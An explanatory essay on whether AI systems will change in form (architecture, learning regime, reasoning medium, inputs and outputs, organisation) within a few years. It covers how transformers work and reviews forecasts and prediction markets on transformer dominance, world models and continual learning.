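# Will AI systems be dramatically different in form within a few years?

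## What it means for an AI system to have a different form

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A neural network has a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, and a fixed pattern of arithmetic that uses them to turn an input into an output. Almost all leading language models use the same pattern, the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. Companies have since made transformers far larger, added new stages of training, and built products in which a model writes out long chains of reasoning and operates other software. Researchers disagree about whether the next few years will bring more changes like these or a different kind of system.

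*Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, includes two prominent sceptics. Yann LeCun doubts that larger language models will ever reach human-level AI, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thinks the field has moved from an "age of scaling" back to an age of research. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, puts the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at roughly 50%. But according to the article, most leading researchers expect more data and computing power to keep improving the best models in the immediate future.

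These views conflict less than they seem to, because "different" can mean two things. Capability is what a system can do. Form is how it is built and how it works, and it has five parts:

- the core, or architecture: the pattern of computation inside the neural network;
- the learning regime: how and when the weights get their values;
- the reasoning medium: what carries the intermediate steps of thinking, either written text or vectors (lists of numbers) inside the network;
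- the inputs and outputs: text, images, sound, actions;
- the organisation: how a model works together with tools, stored memory and other models.

Someone may expect a huge rise in capability but no change in the core. Knowing in some detail how a present-day system works makes it easier to see what would count as a change in any of the five.

### From text to the next token

Before the network processes the words "the dog barked", a program cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, described an English–German translator with a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens. The network then looks up a vector for each token, 512 numbers long in that model, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, since the next step would otherwise ignore word order.

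That next step is attention, which mixes information between tokens. The network multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get three new vectors, a query, a key and a value. In the plain account that Raschka gives in *A Visual Guide to Attention Variants in Modern LLMs*, the query represents the information a token needs, the key represents what a token offers for matching, and the value is the content that gets passed on. The whole operation fits in one line:

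Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V are matrices that hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and d is the number of entries in each key. Softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1 by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total.

Suppose the network is updating "barked", each key has four entries, and the query for "barked" is (2, 0, 1, 0). The calculation below uses invented numbers for the rest.

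| Token | Key | Query × key | Divided by √4 | e to that power | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (1, 0) |
| dog | (1, 0, 2, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (0, 1) |
| barked | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (1, 1) |

The result for "barked" is 0.09 × (1, 0) + 0.67 × (0, 1) + 0.24 × (1, 1), or (0.33, 0.91). Two thirds of the weight is on "dog", roughly as one would hope, since a reader also needs "dog" to make sense of "barked". The weights follow from the three matrices, whose values come from training.

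Dividing by √d offsets the tendency of longer vectors to produce larger scores. If the entries of queries and keys were random numbers with variance 1, their dot product would have variance d. Without the division, "dog" would already take 87% of the weight in the example. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that very large scores push softmax into a region where training has almost no effect.

Language models add a mask so that each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens. When the network updates "dog", it sets the score for the later word "barked" to minus infinity, which gives that word a weight of zero. The network also runs attention several times in parallel, in heads that each have their own matrices (eight heads in the 2017 model). One head may pick up nearby words while another picks up grammatical links.

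After attention, a small feed-forward network processes each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, sets negative numbers to zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The model adds the output of the attention step to that step's input, and does the same for the feed-forward step. The two steps together make a layer. The 2017 model had stacks of six layers. DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, has 61, as Raschka notes in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* (2025).

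After its final layer, the network turns the last token's vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the network again to get the next. It keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory so it doesn't have to recompute them.

During training, a transformer can process all the positions in a text at once, whereas older recurrent networks had to process them one by one. But the computation required for attention grows with the square of the text's length. A text of 1,000 tokens has about a million pairs of tokens to compare, and one of 100,000 tokens has about ten billion.

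### How the weights get their values

Training begins with pretraining, in which the network predicts the next token at every position in a text. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, so it is about 1.39 if that probability was 25% and 0.69 if it was 50%. An algorithm calculates how a tiny change in each weight would alter the penalty, then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it. This process repeats over trillions of tokens.

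Few developers of strong models publish all the stages of training. The Allen Institute for AI does, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a fairly typical modern sequence. The institute pretrained its models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, continued on 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and questions with answers, and then trained on long documents so that the models could handle inputs of about 65,000 tokens. It then fine-tuned them on example answers with written-out reasoning and trained them on pairs of better and worse answers.

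The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. Much of it now uses verifiable rewards, which come from tasks such as mathematics and programming where a program can check the answer. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), an analysis of the energy used to make Olmo 3, splits this stage into a generator, which runs the model to produce attempts, and a trainer, which updates the weights using those attempts. The generator takes most of the time and energy.

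The division of effort between the stages varies and seems to be shifting. The larger Olmo 3 model took about 56 days to train on a cluster of up to 1,024 processors, and pretraining and its two follow-ups took 47 of them. But at the frontier (the models at or near the best general capability of their time), the later stages have started to match and overtake general pretraining in the amount of computing they use, according to Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) in *From AGI to ASI*, a report written mostly at Google DeepMind.

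### What happens after release

A frontier model stops learning once a company deploys it. Its weights stay fixed, so praise or correction in a chat does not alter them. When a chatbot "remembers" a user, a program has stored notes in a separate database and put them back into the input, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains. The provider can train the model further and release an update. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), a mathematical description of these systems, puts the interval between such updates at weeks to months. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, finds the arrangement bizarre. "Their weights never change", he says in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, and he doubts that anything that has stopped learning can have real expertise.

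A frozen model can still do more computation on a hard problem than on an easy one by writing out intermediate steps. Each token passes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much the network can compute before it produces the next one. The tokens in the intermediate steps each get their own pass through all the layers, and later tokens can draw on them through attention. The "Think" versions of Olmo 3 write out such steps before every final answer, while the "Instruct" versions skip them to save time.

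Models also use tools through text. The model writes a request in an agreed format, for instance the name of a search function and the words to search for. An ordinary program carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues from there. A system that repeats this loop many times to complete a task is usually called an agent.

### Small and large changes

One way to judge the size of a change is to call it large if it would make at least one step in the description just given wrong. A small change leaves every step in place and alters only how much of it is done or how efficiently it runs.

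| Part of form | A small change | A large change |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Several attention heads share the same keys and values | Most layers keep a running summary of the text and no longer compare tokens pair by pair |
| Learning regime | A longer run of reinforcement learning before release | Weights that go on changing while people use the system |
| Reasoning medium | Longer written reasoning before the answer | Many steps of reasoning in internal vectors, with no text |
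| Inputs and outputs | Photographs, cut into patches that the network treats like tokens | A simulated environment that responds to a user's movements, in place of text |
| Organisation | One model with an added search tool | A large group of agents that divide a project among themselves |

The shared keys and values in the first row are called grouped-query attention, which is meant to reduce the memory the program needs for earlier tokens. Raschka reports tests in which models with and without it performed about equally well. The running summary in the same row is linear attention, whose computation grows in proportion to length. Google's Genie 3 is an existing example of the simulated environment. It renders a scene from a written description, and an agent can move about in that scene for a few minutes.

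The boundary between the columns isn't sharp. For example, Google's Gemma 2 restricted every second attention layer to the most recent 4,096 tokens. Its successor, Gemma 3, did this in five layers out of six and cut the window to 1,024 tokens. Raschka compares the technique to an adjustable knob. If developers turned it far enough, little would remain of the idea that each token can draw on all earlier ones, although no single step would look like a break.

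### Form and capability can change separately

An AI system's capability can change a lot while its core barely changes, as the Olmo models show. Ettinger and colleagues compare their Olmo 3.1 Think with OLMo 2 Instruct, an earlier model of the same size, 32 billion weights. The score rose from 0.9 to 78.1 on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, and from 10.6 to 83.3 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. On PopQA, which tests factual recall, it fell from 37.2 to 30.9. Both models are transformers, and the main difference in the core is that the newer one restricts some of its attention layers to a limited window of text, which reduces computation.

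This comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the newer model also had different data, much more reinforcement learning and long written reasoning. Those differences also changed its form, in the learning regime and the reasoning medium, though only slightly by the test above. In a cleaner comparison from the same project, the team ran Olmo 3 Think's reinforcement learning for longer, changed nothing else about its form, and got the better Olmo 3.1 Think.

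The core of an AI system can also change a lot without users noticing much difference. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next replaced three out of every four attention layers with a form of linear attention to reduce the compute needed for long inputs. Raschka describes designs of this kind as trading slightly weaker performance for that saving. At most, a user would notice a change in price and speed.

So it is hard to infer a change in form from a jump in test scores, or to predict a jump from a new core. Even specialists struggle to tell what caused an improvement because, as Raschka points out, models differ in data, training technique and settings all at once, and developers often document these badly. Form may still limit capability, since the present form may be unable to deliver some abilities at any scale. Researchers most often name lasting learning on the job, but the claim that form limits a particular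 ability needs its own evidence.

### Evolution or paradigm shift

Researchers usually call large changes of form "paradigm shifts", and Genewein and colleagues make the most careful attempt to define the term. They describe the current paradigm as pretraining large transformers on human-generated data, fine-tuning them in several stages, freezing the weights, and boosting performance at run time with written reasoning, document retrieval and tools. They report a fairly broad consensus that this paradigm is not enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as at least median human performance on a very broad set of cognitive tasks.

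They then divide the possible remedies into evolutions of the current paradigm and paradigm shifts. Evolutions are topics that a very large research community is already working on with frontier-scale models. Examples include near-unlimited context (the amount of text a model can draw on at once), continual learning (lasting improvement from experience without the loss of earlier knowledge), and training agents to make sound decisions in interactive settings. They think some of these evolutions will be necessary for AGI. Paradigm shifts are more dramatic changes, such as completely new architectures or optimisation procedures, hardware that imitates spiking neurons, analogue computing, pretraining by reinforcement learning, or explicit representations of a world model (a model that predicts how an environment will change). They expect such shifts mainly as a response to the current paradigm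 reaching its limits, and they call predicting true shifts and their effects "near impossible".

This view has some merit, because a new design's advantages may appear only at large scale, and reaching that scale takes heavy investment and engineering with hardware and software that may not suit it, as Genewein and colleagues also note. But their conclusion follows partly from how they define a shift. If topics with many researchers and visible progress count as evolutions, only changes that nobody can foresee are left to count as shifts. Their conclusion therefore doesn't mean that no large change of form is foreseeable.

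Their examples also blur the distinction between a shift and an evolution of the current paradigm. They list world models both as a shift and as a promising development of the current paradigm. They also place Mamba, a design that doesn't use attention, under evolution, although it seems to qualify as a new architecture.

The classification matters most for continual learning, and here other researchers disagree with them. Behrouz and Mirrokni, also at Google, call their approach to it a new paradigm in the title of their announcement, *Introducing Nested Learning* (2025). Different parts of their network update at different speeds, and they treat the architecture and the training rule as the same kind of thing. Sutton goes further, according to Patel's summary in *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview. Sutton thinks language models can't learn on the job however large they get, so continual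 learning needs a new architecture. He expects that architecture to eliminate the separate training phase and make the present approach obsolete.

Patel doubts the last step. A pretrained model gets some answers right from the start, which gives reinforcement learning something to build on, so he asks why researchers shouldn't begin there. Sutton answers that a language model in ordinary use has no goal and gets no signal about which response was right, so it has nothing to learn from. He adds that methods that started from human knowledge have historically lost to methods that learn from experience and computation. The second argument rests on a historical pattern, and Sutton concedes in the same conversation that nothing in principle forbids starting with human knowledge. The first argument looks weaker for tasks with checkable answers. Patel brings up the mathematics olympiad, where pretrained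 models further trained with reinforcement learning had reached gold-medal level. Sutton replies that mathematics resembles planning by calculation, whereas facts about the physical world have to come from experience.

Others expect no break from current systems at all. According to the publication Transformer, Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thinks continued scaling will produce something indistinguishable from human continual learning. A model with a long enough input and good enough notes might then seem to learn on the job even though its weights don't change.

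A headline announcing that someone has "solved continual learning" could refer to any of three changes, which the five parts of form help to distinguish. A model that appears to learn through longer inputs and better notes has changed only slightly in form. The learning regime also changes only slightly if the provider retrains a small share of the weights every few weeks, which is what *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* means by continual learning. Updating the weights during use would change the learning regime greatly, and would also change the core greatly if it required something like the network of Behrouz and Mirrokni.

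The number of past paradigm shifts also depends on where the line is drawn. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander asks how much of a new paradigm AGI would need and arranges the field's landmarks as an evolutionary tree. The tree includes the transformer in 2017, training on human feedback in 2022 and written reasoning in 2024. Genewein and colleagues treat the last two as ingredients of the current paradigm. Alexander's list therefore has three landmarks since 2017, the last two only two years apart, but only the transformer counts as a paradigm shift if the core has to be replaced.

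## What has been predicted, and how past predictions turned out

Forecasts about the form of AI systems, like counts of past paradigm shifts, depend on what counts as a dramatic change. A few forecasters have defined this in writing, with a date, explicit odds and resolution criteria (the rules that decide whether a forecast came true). Many others haven't, including Yann LeCun, whose prediction is probably the best known.

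### LeCun's three to five years

In January 2025 LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said at the World Economic Forum's *Debating Technology* session in Davos that he expected a new paradigm of AI architectures to emerge "within the next three to five years". The deadline for that prediction therefore falls between January 2028 and January 2030. He named four abilities that he thinks intelligent behaviour needs and large language models lack: understanding the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning, and complex planning.

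LeCun's argument starts from the difference between words and video. A language model can't predict the next word with certainty, but it can give every word a probability because the dictionary is finite. Nobody can list all the possible next moments of a video. LeCun concludes that the techniques behind language models won't teach a system how the physical world behaves. Without that knowledge, the system can't predict the results of its actions, so it can't plan. He wants world models that learn from video and other sensor data and predict at a more abstract level than single pixels.

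LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and co-founded AMI Labs to build world models. Since then he has stated his view more strongly. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he called world models the next AI revolution and ruled out human-level intelligence from language models. In April 2026 he called the industry's bet on language models "complete BS" (Brown University, 2026). In July he told a Paris audience that language models are essentially useless for video and industrial sensor data (French Tech Journal, *LeCun at RAISE*, 2026).

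Reasoning has become the hardest of the four missing abilities to deny. Kahn notes that AI systems had begun to tackle unproved mathematical conjectures by January 2026, and they have gone further since. In response, LeCun told Gamble in *AI for the Real World* that a model which writes out its steps doesn't search for an answer, and that written reasoning is a very inefficient way to approximate real reasoning. That may be right, but he is now objecting to the form the reasoning takes, whereas in 2025 he said that language models couldn't reason at all.

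It is also unclear what would make the prediction true. "Emerge" could mean a convincing prototype, a product, or the replacement of language models at the frontier. World models already exist as prototypes, so on the weakest reading the paradigm has arguably emerged. LeCun's own idea of a revolution doesn't resolve the ambiguity. In a Le Monde interview cited in CNIL's *From language models to world models*, he counted deep learning as the first revolution in AI and chatbots as the second, even though the chatbots of 2022 had the same core as the translator of 2017.

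In August 2026, FutureSearch's *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs* gave a 15% chance that a world model from AMI would outperform frontier language models on a recognised benchmark before 2028. Its median forecast for the company's first public product, model or programming interface was May 2028, with an 80% interval from March 2027 to January 2031. LeCun had told the BBC in July that AMI would spend the rest of the year refining its model and hoped for industrial uses in 2027.

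The 15% is low partly because AMI must release a system and someone must compare it with language models, not just with other world models, on a recognised test. A success by another company wouldn't count, though it would help LeCun's case. The forecaster also admits to believing in language models, which may have lowered the estimate.

Other researchers give wider time ranges. Jessica Taylor's yearly collection of such statements, *2025 in AI predictions*, includes several about form. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, guesses that systems designed to excel where language models fall short will first appear between 2029 and 2035, and that they may still contain language models. Richard Sutton expects language models to stay at the leading edge for no more than about a decade. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, tends to say "probably 5 to 25 years" for the next paradigm and adds that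 nobody knows. By contrast, Bob McGrew, formerly head of research at OpenAI, thinks the fundamental concepts are transformers, scaled pretraining, reasoning, and wider inputs and outputs, and that observers in 2035 will see no new trends beyond them.

These windows hardly contradict one another. Only McGrew's forecast excludes a new paradigm in the early 2030s, and only LeCun's requires one by 2030.

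### The wager over the transformer

Sasha Rush, a computer scientist at Cornell Tech, and Jonathan Frankle, whom Rush described at the time as a Harvard professor, made a bet on whether a "Transformer-like" model will still hold the best results on most language-processing benchmarks on 1 January 2027. Frankle bet that one will.

Rush explained his side to Potts (2022) in *Podcast episode*. He had been impressed by S4, a state-space model that keeps a fixed-size internal state and updates it at every token. He had also reviewed the transformer's first five years for a talk and was somewhat disappointed to find that nothing important in its core had changed. He wanted to bet on scientists finding something new.

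Even so, Rush expected to lose. Training a very large model takes years of planning, a lot of hardware and purpose-built software, so developers avoid big risks with the architecture even if a better one exists. Chip designers then build for the transformer, which makes alternatives harder to try. Rush said the bet was as much about the sociology of science as about language processing. A win for Frankle would therefore show that the transformer kept its lead, but it would be only weak evidence that the transformer was the best architecture.

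will_aldred and elifland wrote a question on the wager for the forecasting site Metaculus, *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024). In October 2024, 13 forecasters gave the transformer a 72% chance. The forecast had reached 90% at some point in 2025, before October, with 16 forecasters, and 98% by October 2025, with 19.

In *Is attention all you need?*, a market on the play-money site Manifold, traders bet on the same wager. They gave the transformer a 56% chance in August 2025 and a 64% chance in April 2026, when the market had 129 traders. So two groups' estimates for the same bet were about 40 points apart in the autumn of 2025.

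Some of that gap comes from doubt about what counts as a transformer. When a trader on Manifold asked about Jamba, a hybrid of attention and state-space layers, the reply was that a hybrid qualifies as long as the added components wouldn't be breakthroughs on their own. That didn't settle whether Jamba qualifies. Another participant had checked with Rush and reported that a mixture of experts (a design in which only a few of many sub-networks run for each token) is a transformer if the experts are. Rush told Potts that he and Frankle would have to work out how to treat diffusion models, which start from noise and refine the whole output step by step. A trader who thinks hybrids will lead, and that Rush might win on a technicality, has a reason to stay well below 98%.

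The other part is thin trading. At a price of 64, a trader who believed the probability was 98% would expect a profit of about half the stake within nine months. In a busy market, such traders would push the price up until that profit was gone. But total trading over the life of this market was only about 25,000 units of play money, and few people seem to have cared enough to correct the price. One trader who had bet against the transformer did sell, expecting researchers to mostly give up looking for new architectures and work on better reinforcement learning instead. That trader still expected AI systems to change form, but in how they learn rather than in their core architecture.

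Manifold's stricter question, *Will there be a significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture*, avoids some of the ambiguity and sets three conditions for the end of 2026. The new design must differ meaningfully from a transformer that writes one token after another, though a significant fusion of a transformer with other components counts. It must also be significantly better than earlier language models in some important respect, such as the amount of training data it needs, and it must be roughly on par with them at most tasks. Mixture of experts doesn't qualify, but text diffusion could.

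Manifold traders put the odds at 39% in September 2025, when only six had traded on the question, and at 28% in May 2026, when 22 had. Some of the traders are bots, which also have trouble interpreting the wording. One bot posted an estimate of 75% because a new state-space design, Mamba-3, appeared to meet all three conditions, with the caveat that the estimate would drop by more than 30 points if the criteria required deployment or leading results. A human trader bet against this and suggested that the bot reread the criteria.

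Manifold's *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?* has the longest horizon of the four questions in the table below. It is also broader, covering language, vision, multimodal learning and time-series forecasting, and it resolves "yes" only if transformers lose their lead in most of these fields.

| Question | Site | Date of the odds | Participants | Implied chance of a change |
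|---|---|---|---|---|
| No transformer-like model leads most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027 | Metaculus | October 2025 | 19 | 2% |
| The same | Manifold | April 2026 | 129 | 36% |
| A significant advance in frontier architecture by the end of 2026 | Manifold | May 2026 | 22 | 28% |
| Transformers lose their dominance in deep learning before 2028 | Manifold | April 2026 | 6 | 15% |

The second and third rows are inconsistent. If a design that isn't transformer-like leads most language benchmarks in January, it will almost certainly meet the stricter question's conditions too, since it will be different, better at something important and at least on par elsewhere. The stricter question can also resolve positively in other ways, such as through a hybrid that Rush and Frankle would both call transformer-like. Its odds should therefore be at least as high, but they were eight points lower.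 The prices come from a month apart, but nothing obvious happened in between to explain the gap, and errors of this size are normal in markets with so little trading.

Whether a model counts as a transformer can depend on the question. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, which relies mostly on linear attention, is a transformer under Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, which counts linear attention as attention and considers only how most of the mixing between tokens is done. Under the stricter question, it might well be a "significant fusion". Its core has changed a lot if the test is whether a step in the standard description has become wrong.

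The questions about later dates have so few participants that they hardly count as evidence. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini asked his readers whether the best AI system would still be recognisable as a slightly modified transformer. In Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Will we still use (slight modifications of) transformer-based LLMs*, four traders put the odds at 80% for 1 January 2027 and 52% for 1 January 2030. If the transformer survives to the first date, those odds imply about a 65% chance that it survives the next three years, or roughly a 13% chance each year that something replaces it.

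### Latent reasoning and learning in 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, contains unusually specific forecasts about parts of form other than the core. In the scenario, the leading company's model is training continuously in January 2027, and its weights change every day. Two breakthroughs follow in March. One is a better way to train a model on the results of its own work when that work takes a lot of computation. The other is "neuralese", the scenario's term for latent reasoning, in which a model carries its intermediate thinking and memory in internal vectors instead of text.

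Reasoning in vectors is attractive because a vector with thousands of entries can hold far more information than a token, which conveys at most about 17 bits when picked from a vocabulary of 100,000. If frontier models reasoned this way, the medium of their reasoning would have changed greatly, and people could no longer read the steps.

*My AI Predictions for 2027*, a reply to the scenario, makes the opposite forecast, that language models will still reason in text at the end of 2027. It also predicts that most breakthroughs will come more from advances in memory, reasoning or agency than from a direct rise in general intelligence. The two forecasts can be tested against each other fairly cleanly, though a model that mixes text with vectors would make the result ambiguous.

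Another open forecast, from State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), is that after a month of working for customers, an agent will fail half as often on unfamiliar tasks, with no change to its model. This would be a real gain in capability, and many people would call it continual learning. But better notes and a longer input might be enough to achieve it, with little change in the system's form.

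### What experts think is missing

Large surveys of AI researchers mostly concern capability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the RAND Corporation, reports the results of the most recent large survey. The median respondent expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. The median for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. Researchers answered in 2023, before models that write out long chains of reasoning appeared, so the forecasts are old. Both questions went to the same field, yet the medians were 69 years apart, which also shows how much the wording matters.

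The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence polled 475 people, most of them researchers, for its 2025 panel on the future of AI research, and 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence. This is good evidence that most of the field thought current approaches were missing something, but poor evidence that AI systems will change dramatically in form within a few years. Respondents who thought the missing piece was a better memory module would have given the same answer as those who wanted to start again from scratch, and neither group had to give a date.

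Kahn described the main positions put forward at Davos in January 2026. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said AI models would replace the work of all software developers within a year and reach Nobel-level research in several fields within two. Demis Hassabis put the chance of AGI within the decade at 50%, but not through models built exactly like today's. He thought "one or two more breakthroughs" might be necessary. LeCun wanted a completely different approach.

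People who expect the present design to be enough can point out that critics have named one missing ability after another, and that more training has often supplied it with little change to the core design, as the Olmo models' gains in mathematics illustrate. Rush's argument that money and hardware will keep flowing to the design that already works also supports their view. Hassabis would reply that more training hasn't yet produced learning from a few examples, continuous learning, long-term memory, or better reasoning and planning. His objection is now weaker for reasoning, where progress has been very fast, but still credible for continuous learning, since companies still freeze their models at release.

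Hassabis takes the success of language models seriously and also explains what they can't do. He expects large foundation models to remain a key component of the final system. But his forecast of "one or two breakthroughs" is hard to prove wrong. Written reasoning might have counted as a breakthrough in 2024, so if Hassabis had made the forecast in 2023, he could have claimed success without any change to the core of the system. LeCun objects that developers can only bolt such abilities onto a language model, and that planning needs an underlying model of the world.

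LeCun's best evidence is that language models pass bar exams, but there are still no domestic robots and no cars that drive themselves everywhere, even though a teenager learns to drive in a few weeks. The gap would probably be smaller if text were enough to learn about the world. This shows that physical tasks may need another kind of model, but not that language models will be replaced in mathematics, programming or office work. AMI's own chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, calls world models complementary to language models, according to FutureSearch. A system with both would be quite close to what Hassabis expects.

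The nine traders in Manifold's *Are Transformers “the last technology to do all of ML” (before AGI)?* gave a 7% chance to transformers alone, 50% to transformers with further breakthroughs, 5% to another kind of large foundation model and 38% to a paradigm shift such as the one LeCun wants. Nine people are too few to settle the question, but the low probability they gave to transformers alone is consistent with the 2025 survey, in which most respondents also doubted scaling alone.

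Counting how many people hold each view has limited value here. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, working in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. They also note that the field lacks resolved forecasts against which to check anyone's judgement. A few resolved forecasts do exist about the form of AI systems.

### Forecasts that have come due

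In mid-2025, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, writing as Testingthewaters, predicted that the core and the learning regime would change at the same time. Testingthewaters was about 75% confident that before February 2026 a small model of a new kind, probably from a small laboratory, would match GPT-4 in language, keep updating its weights as it worked, and have effectively no limit on context. This confidence came mainly from the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a tiny network with striking scores on puzzle tests.

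Commenters were far more doubtful. One gave the prediction a 10% chance because they thought the time was too short. Another put the chance at close to 1% that a new architecture would surpass transformers within two years, which would be harder to achieve. Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* grades the forecast as false.

Part of the prediction was easier to meet than it looked. The author asked for a model at least ten times smaller than GPT-4, which was rumoured to have 1.8 trillion weights, so any model under 180 billion would qualify. One commenter pointed out that ordinary open transformers with about 70 billion weights were already roughly as good as the original GPT-4. The prediction failed because the new design didn't arrive. One failed forecast at 75% confidence doesn't prove bad judgement, since a quarter of such forecasts should fail. But the author became less confident within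 weeks, after further tests of the puzzle-solving network and the strong results of GPT-5.

Forecasters who bet on the transformer did better. Metaculus' *Will transformer derived architectures still be state of the art* opened in July 2020 and concerned December 2025. The forecast was 85% in October 2024, with 61 forecasters, and 94% just before the question closed. Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?* was even more generous to the transformer, which would lose only to a design at least as different from it as it was from the recurrent networks before it. Traders still gave the transformer only a 68% chance in December 2024, and 97% near the close.

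Transformers did still lead. The late forecasts of 94% and 97% deserve little credit, because there was almost no time left for a surprise. The earlier forecasts are more informative. A year or so ahead, Manifold's traders gave a 32% chance of a revolution as large as that of 2017, and Metaculus forecasters gave a 15% chance of a similar event. Both groups were right to think it unlikely, but Manifold's traders were again less confident in transformers. This is some reason to think that their 64% on the Rush and Frankle wager is also too low.

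The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has graded 69 of its own predictions since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Four of them concern the core:

- Deep learning would continue to dominate without major alternatives (for 2019, a partial hit).
- Attention would spread from language to computer vision (for 2021, a hit).
- Transformers would replace recurrent networks in world models for game-playing agents, and those agents would surpass humans (for 2022, a hit).
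- Small hybrids of transformers and convolutional networks, an older design for images, would match the best image classifier with a tenth of its weights (for 2022, a hit).

The grading was lenient, which makes this record look better than it is. The evidence given for the third prediction is that two projects made "progress in this direction". For the fourth, Google's MaxViT reached 89.53% accuracy with 475 million weights, compared with 90.88% and 2.44 billion for the larger model. It was therefore about a fifth of the size, not the predicted tenth, and slightly less accurate. A strict grader would have called that a near miss. All four predictions also favoured designs that were already ahead, and none was about a challenger replacing the leading design in language models.

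Taylor's collection also includes a bet about the training algorithm. In October 2024, Jack Gallagher bet that within a year most people would no longer use Adam, the standard rule for turning calculated errors into adjustments of the weights. Taylor calls this partially correct. A rival rule, Muon, became popular and was used by the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM 4.5, two strong Chinese models. This was a small change of form, because replacing Adam leaves every step of training in place. Two forecasts in the collection expected a change of form in 2025, and this was the one that partly succeeded.

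### The record of *AI 2027*

It is too early to check the scenario's forecasts about latent reasoning, but many of its forecasts about capability, computing power and business can be checked. At the start of 2026, its authors graded the predictions for 2025. They estimated that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace and that most of the qualitative descriptions were on schedule. Computer-using agents had appeared but struggled to find many users, as predicted, while specialised coding agents had spread quickly. The authors had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead, but the lead among American companies was at most two months.

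*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a later grading, puts progress at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. This doesn't show that progress sped up since the earlier grading, because the later one leaves out some older predictions, including those for benchmarks in mid-2025. According to the update, the scenario's section on early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", was very close to events. The section on mid-2026 was less accurate. In it, China's government merges the country's AI projects and prioritizes acquiring computing power, and there is no sign that this has happened.

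If progress runs at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, the breakthrough in latent reasoning that it places in March 2027, 23 months after publication, would arrive between about June 2027 and the start of 2028. The forecasters make this kind of adjustment for the automation of programming, but it is much less convincing for a breakthrough. Coding ability improves a little with every model, so a slower pace has a clear meaning, whereas a new reasoning medium either works at the frontier or doesn't. The speed of benchmark gains in 2025 therefore gives no strong reason to expect the breakthrough in any particular month.

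Only one of the graded predictions is really about form. The scenario predicted that companies would continually update their models, and its authors observed in early 2026 that "finishes training" was becoming a misnomer, since companies kept retraining parts of their models and released new versions more often. This is a modest change in how models are trained, well short of weights that change during use.

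### Errors about form and errors about capability

People who made bold short-term predictions about AI capability were mostly too early. Taylor graded twelve predictions about 2025, ten of which were about capability or its effects. Eight of those ten overestimated what AI would do that year, one was correct, and one underestimated it. In the spring of 2025, for example, Amodei expected AI to write 90% of code within three to six months, which Taylor grades as false in any relevant sense. But these errors were often about timing. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that a survey inside Anthropic in April 2026 gave an average fourfold speed-up for coding, but suggests that employees overestimate the effect. Taylor also points out a selection effect, since people who expect impressive results soon are the most likely to make notable predictions about the near future.

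Survey respondents may have erred in the opposite direction. Their median forecast for when machines will outperform humans at every task moved 13 years closer in a single year, so the earlier forecast was probably too cautious, at least judging by their later answers.

Every clear error so far in forecasts about the core has been to expect too much change. Testingthewaters was wrong by a wide margin, and Manifold's traders gave a revolution too high a probability in hindsight. A forecaster who had predicted each year since 2018 that transformers would still lead in language a year later would have been right every time. But that perfect record is less impressive than it sounds, because the same forecaster would be certain to miss a change if one came.

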